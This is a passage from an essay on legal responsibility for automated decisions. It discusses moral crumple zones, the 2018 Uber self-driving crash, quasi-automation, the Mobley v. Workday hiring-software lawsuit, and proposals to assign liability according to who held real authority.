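Regulators fined Uber as a company, but after a failure, blame often falls on the last person who handled the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A human operator with little control over an automated system can end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its designers.

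One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent the command to close a valve. The operators thought it meant the valve was closed, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame went to them, although somebody else had designed the light to show the command instead of the valve's position. A caseworker who sees "care duties: yes" on her screen and takes it as the bookkeeper's current situation makes much the same mistake.

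A clear case of legal blame comes from Arizona, although the person blamed was monitoring a car, not reviewing decisions about people. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

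She was partly at fault, and the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its safety drivers, and doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. An operator who is partly at fault can still be a moral crumple zone if she answers for the whole failure when she controlled only part of it.

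In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner explains how the law can produce this result and defines the "quasi-automation" that the EDPS later wrote about. His cases are self-driving cars, border searches that rely on airline passenger data, and the moderation of social media posts. Some laws regulate purely automated decisions and others regulate human ones. If a reviewer merely approves what the machine proposes, the deployer may avoid the rules on automation, while the reviewer has to answer under the rules on human conduct as if she had made a choice.

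Wagner argues that the law should consider whether a human reviewer could exercise any real agency, based on factors such as her time, qualifications, access to information and authority to change the result. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed the gap he describes in EU data protection law by extending the duties of the company that produces the score. It did not help a caseworker whose manager reprimands her for a bad decision that she had ninety seconds to check.

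### Mobley v. Workday

The developer is usually the hardest party to reach, because the affected person has no contract with it and may not know its name. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test of whether affected people can hold a developer responsible. Workday sells personnel software to employers and, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, processed almost a million job applications a day in 2024. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued the company in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software and received only rejections.

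Suing the employers would have meant a hundred cases, each about a single refusal that could have had many causes. Suing the developer, Workday, let Mobley argue about what the refusals had in common. But American discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday had not employed or rejected anyone in its own name. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of screening out applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it to.

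Workday calls the claims false. It argues from formal authority, saying that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". The plaintiffs' theory, as summarised by Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, appeals to real authority: Workday applied common screening logic across many employers, so a court can decide once for everybody whether that logic disadvantages certain groups.

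The case has survived several attempts to end it. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In September the plaintiffs asked for class status, saying that individual lawsuits would be unrealistic given their cost and complexity (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). In the latest step, on 10 November, Workday urged the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they could not show the tools had been used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

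Workday's latest argument deserves to be taken seriously, because two employers could buy the same ranking tool and use it very differently. A recruiter at one might read every application and glance at the ranking afterwards, while nobody at the other reads anything below the top 20. The ranking would have almost no effect on the first employer's decisions and determine nearly all of the second's. To establish who had real authority, a court might need to examine each employer separately, which would break up the group that made the lawsuit affordable. The plaintiffs can still answer that a ranking biased against older people harms them wherever employers rely on it, and that the differences between employers only affect how many people it harmed.

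The three parties therefore face very different risks.

| | Main exposure | Usual defence | Evidence against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Reversed decisions, fines, damages | A person reviewed the case | Reviews that last seconds, or almost never change a result |
| Developer | Claims from customers and, if *Mobley* succeeds, from rejected applicants | The customer decides | Customers who reject people automatically by score |
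| Reviewer | Reprimand, dismissal and, rarely, prosecution | She followed the system or her instructions | A fact in the file that she had time to read |

Deployers can pay more than human reviewers or affected people can, and they usually have lawyers on staff. Reviewers can pay the least, but losing a job is worse for a caseworker than a fine is for a large company.

### Rights with nobody to enforce them

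California's SB 947 requires a human to corroborate some automated decisions on discipline and dismissal, but it does not let workers sue for damages under it. A worker whose employer skipped the corroboration has to rely on a public authority to act, or find another law that the dismissal broke. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new rights to an explanation and a human review, and the federal court order in the case against the law has delayed that enforcement. People in both states can still sue for discrimination, but the bookkeeper's complaint is about an outdated entry, which is not discrimination.

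A large fine may not survive a court challenge. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced until then. A court in Rome annulled a 15 million euro fine against OpenAI, and one in Luxembourg sent Amazon's 746 million euro fine back to the regulator. Most complaints never lead to a fine. Between 2018 and 2023, the Dutch regulator imposed one in 0.03 per cent of its cases.

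If nobody penalizes a deployer for a mistake, the only consequence may be that the decision is reversed on appeal, which may cost the deployer nothing. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 stays in a skilled nursing facility at 16,000 dollars each, the average that traditional Medicare paid in 2023. At the rates in the table on care after hospital, patients appeal 18 of these refusals and win 17. The insurer then pays for 17 stays it owed anyway and keeps more than 1.3 million dollars on the other 83, less the price of any cheaper care it provides instead. This doesn't prove that insurers refuse care on purpose, but an insurer that improves its first decisions loses money unless quality ratings or regulators make up the difference.

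Two recent decisions, discussed in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026), show that an employer can also defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI. An applicant who suspects that software rejected her may spend a year in court without finding out.

### Should liability follow real authority?

One remedy for moral crumple zones is to make each party answer for what it controlled, regardless of who signed the decision. Suppose the refusal was a mistake and cost the bookkeeper 8,000 euros in earnings.

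| What went wrong (invented cases) | Who controlled it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker had fifteen minutes and a telephone, and did not ask about day care | Caseworker | The service pays, and may discipline her |
| The caseworker had ninety seconds and a target for agreeing with the system | Management | The service pays, and may not blame her |
| A software update counted care duties twice, and the developer told nobody | Developer | The service pays, and recovers the money from the developer |

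The bookkeeper gets her money from the service in each case. She dealt only with the service, and she should not have to investigate its internal affairs to find out whom to sue. Employers in most legal systems already pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work. Who held real authority would matter afterwards, when the service, the developer and the caseworker settle who bears the loss.

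This would stop a service from protecting itself by adding a signature, so it would gain little from reviewers who only click to approve. Developers would have a reason to warn customers about faults and to object if a customer used a ranking to reject people automatically. They would also charge more, or write contracts that pass the risk back to the customer. A small municipality might sign such a contract because it needs the software, and then be liable for choices it never made. Lawmakers could prevent this by invalidating such clauses for faults the customer could not have discovered.

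Applied carelessly, though, the principle would reward reviewers for not reading the files. Anna, who reads every file and controls her decisions, would answer for her mistakes, while Clara, who reads none, could say that the system had decided. Every caseworker would soon work like Clara. Responsibility must therefore depend on the authority a reviewer could have used, given her time, her information and her freedom to disagree. Clara is responsible by that test, because she had the same fifteen minutes as Anna. Boris, who saw the errors but kept quiet for fear of his supervisor, is mostly not responsible. Even Anna should not be penalised for an honest misjudgement, or she will start to rely on the recommendation to avoid blame, as the Kentucky judges seem to have done.

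Another difficulty is that any one of several parties could often have prevented the same mistake. The bookkeeper would have got her course if the developer had put a box for day care on the form, if management had set the threshold at 20 per cent, or if the caseworker had asked one more question. A court cannot calculate that the developer was 30 per cent responsible and the caseworker 10, so any division of the 8,000 euros between them will be partly a matter of judgement. Courts divide losses in this way after traffic accidents, but there they can usually reconstruct what each driver did.

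Courts often cannot tell from the records who made a decision. Polish counsellors determined some profiles through the answers they ticked, but the records attributed the results to the software. A judge who relied on those records would have wrongly excused the counsellors and blamed the ministry's formula. A log containing a caseworker's name and the word "confirmed" could just as easily lead a judge to blame the caseworker for a decision the software made. The evidence that would show who decided, such as the time spent on each case, the instructions to staff and the history of software updates, belongs to the deployer or the developer, who have little interest in producing it.

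The law can respond by deciding who loses when evidence is missing. A court could presume that management controlled the outcome unless the service shows that its reviewer had the time, the facts and the freedom to change it. A service could quickly rebut this presumption with proper logs, but would have to pay if it had kept none. This would sometimes be unfair to a service whose caseworker was careless, but only the service could have recorded what happened.

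The EU has adopted something similar for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. It compensates people for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. A patient injured by faulty medical software may be able to use it against the developer, but the bookkeeper cannot, having lost only a course and the earnings that would have come with it.
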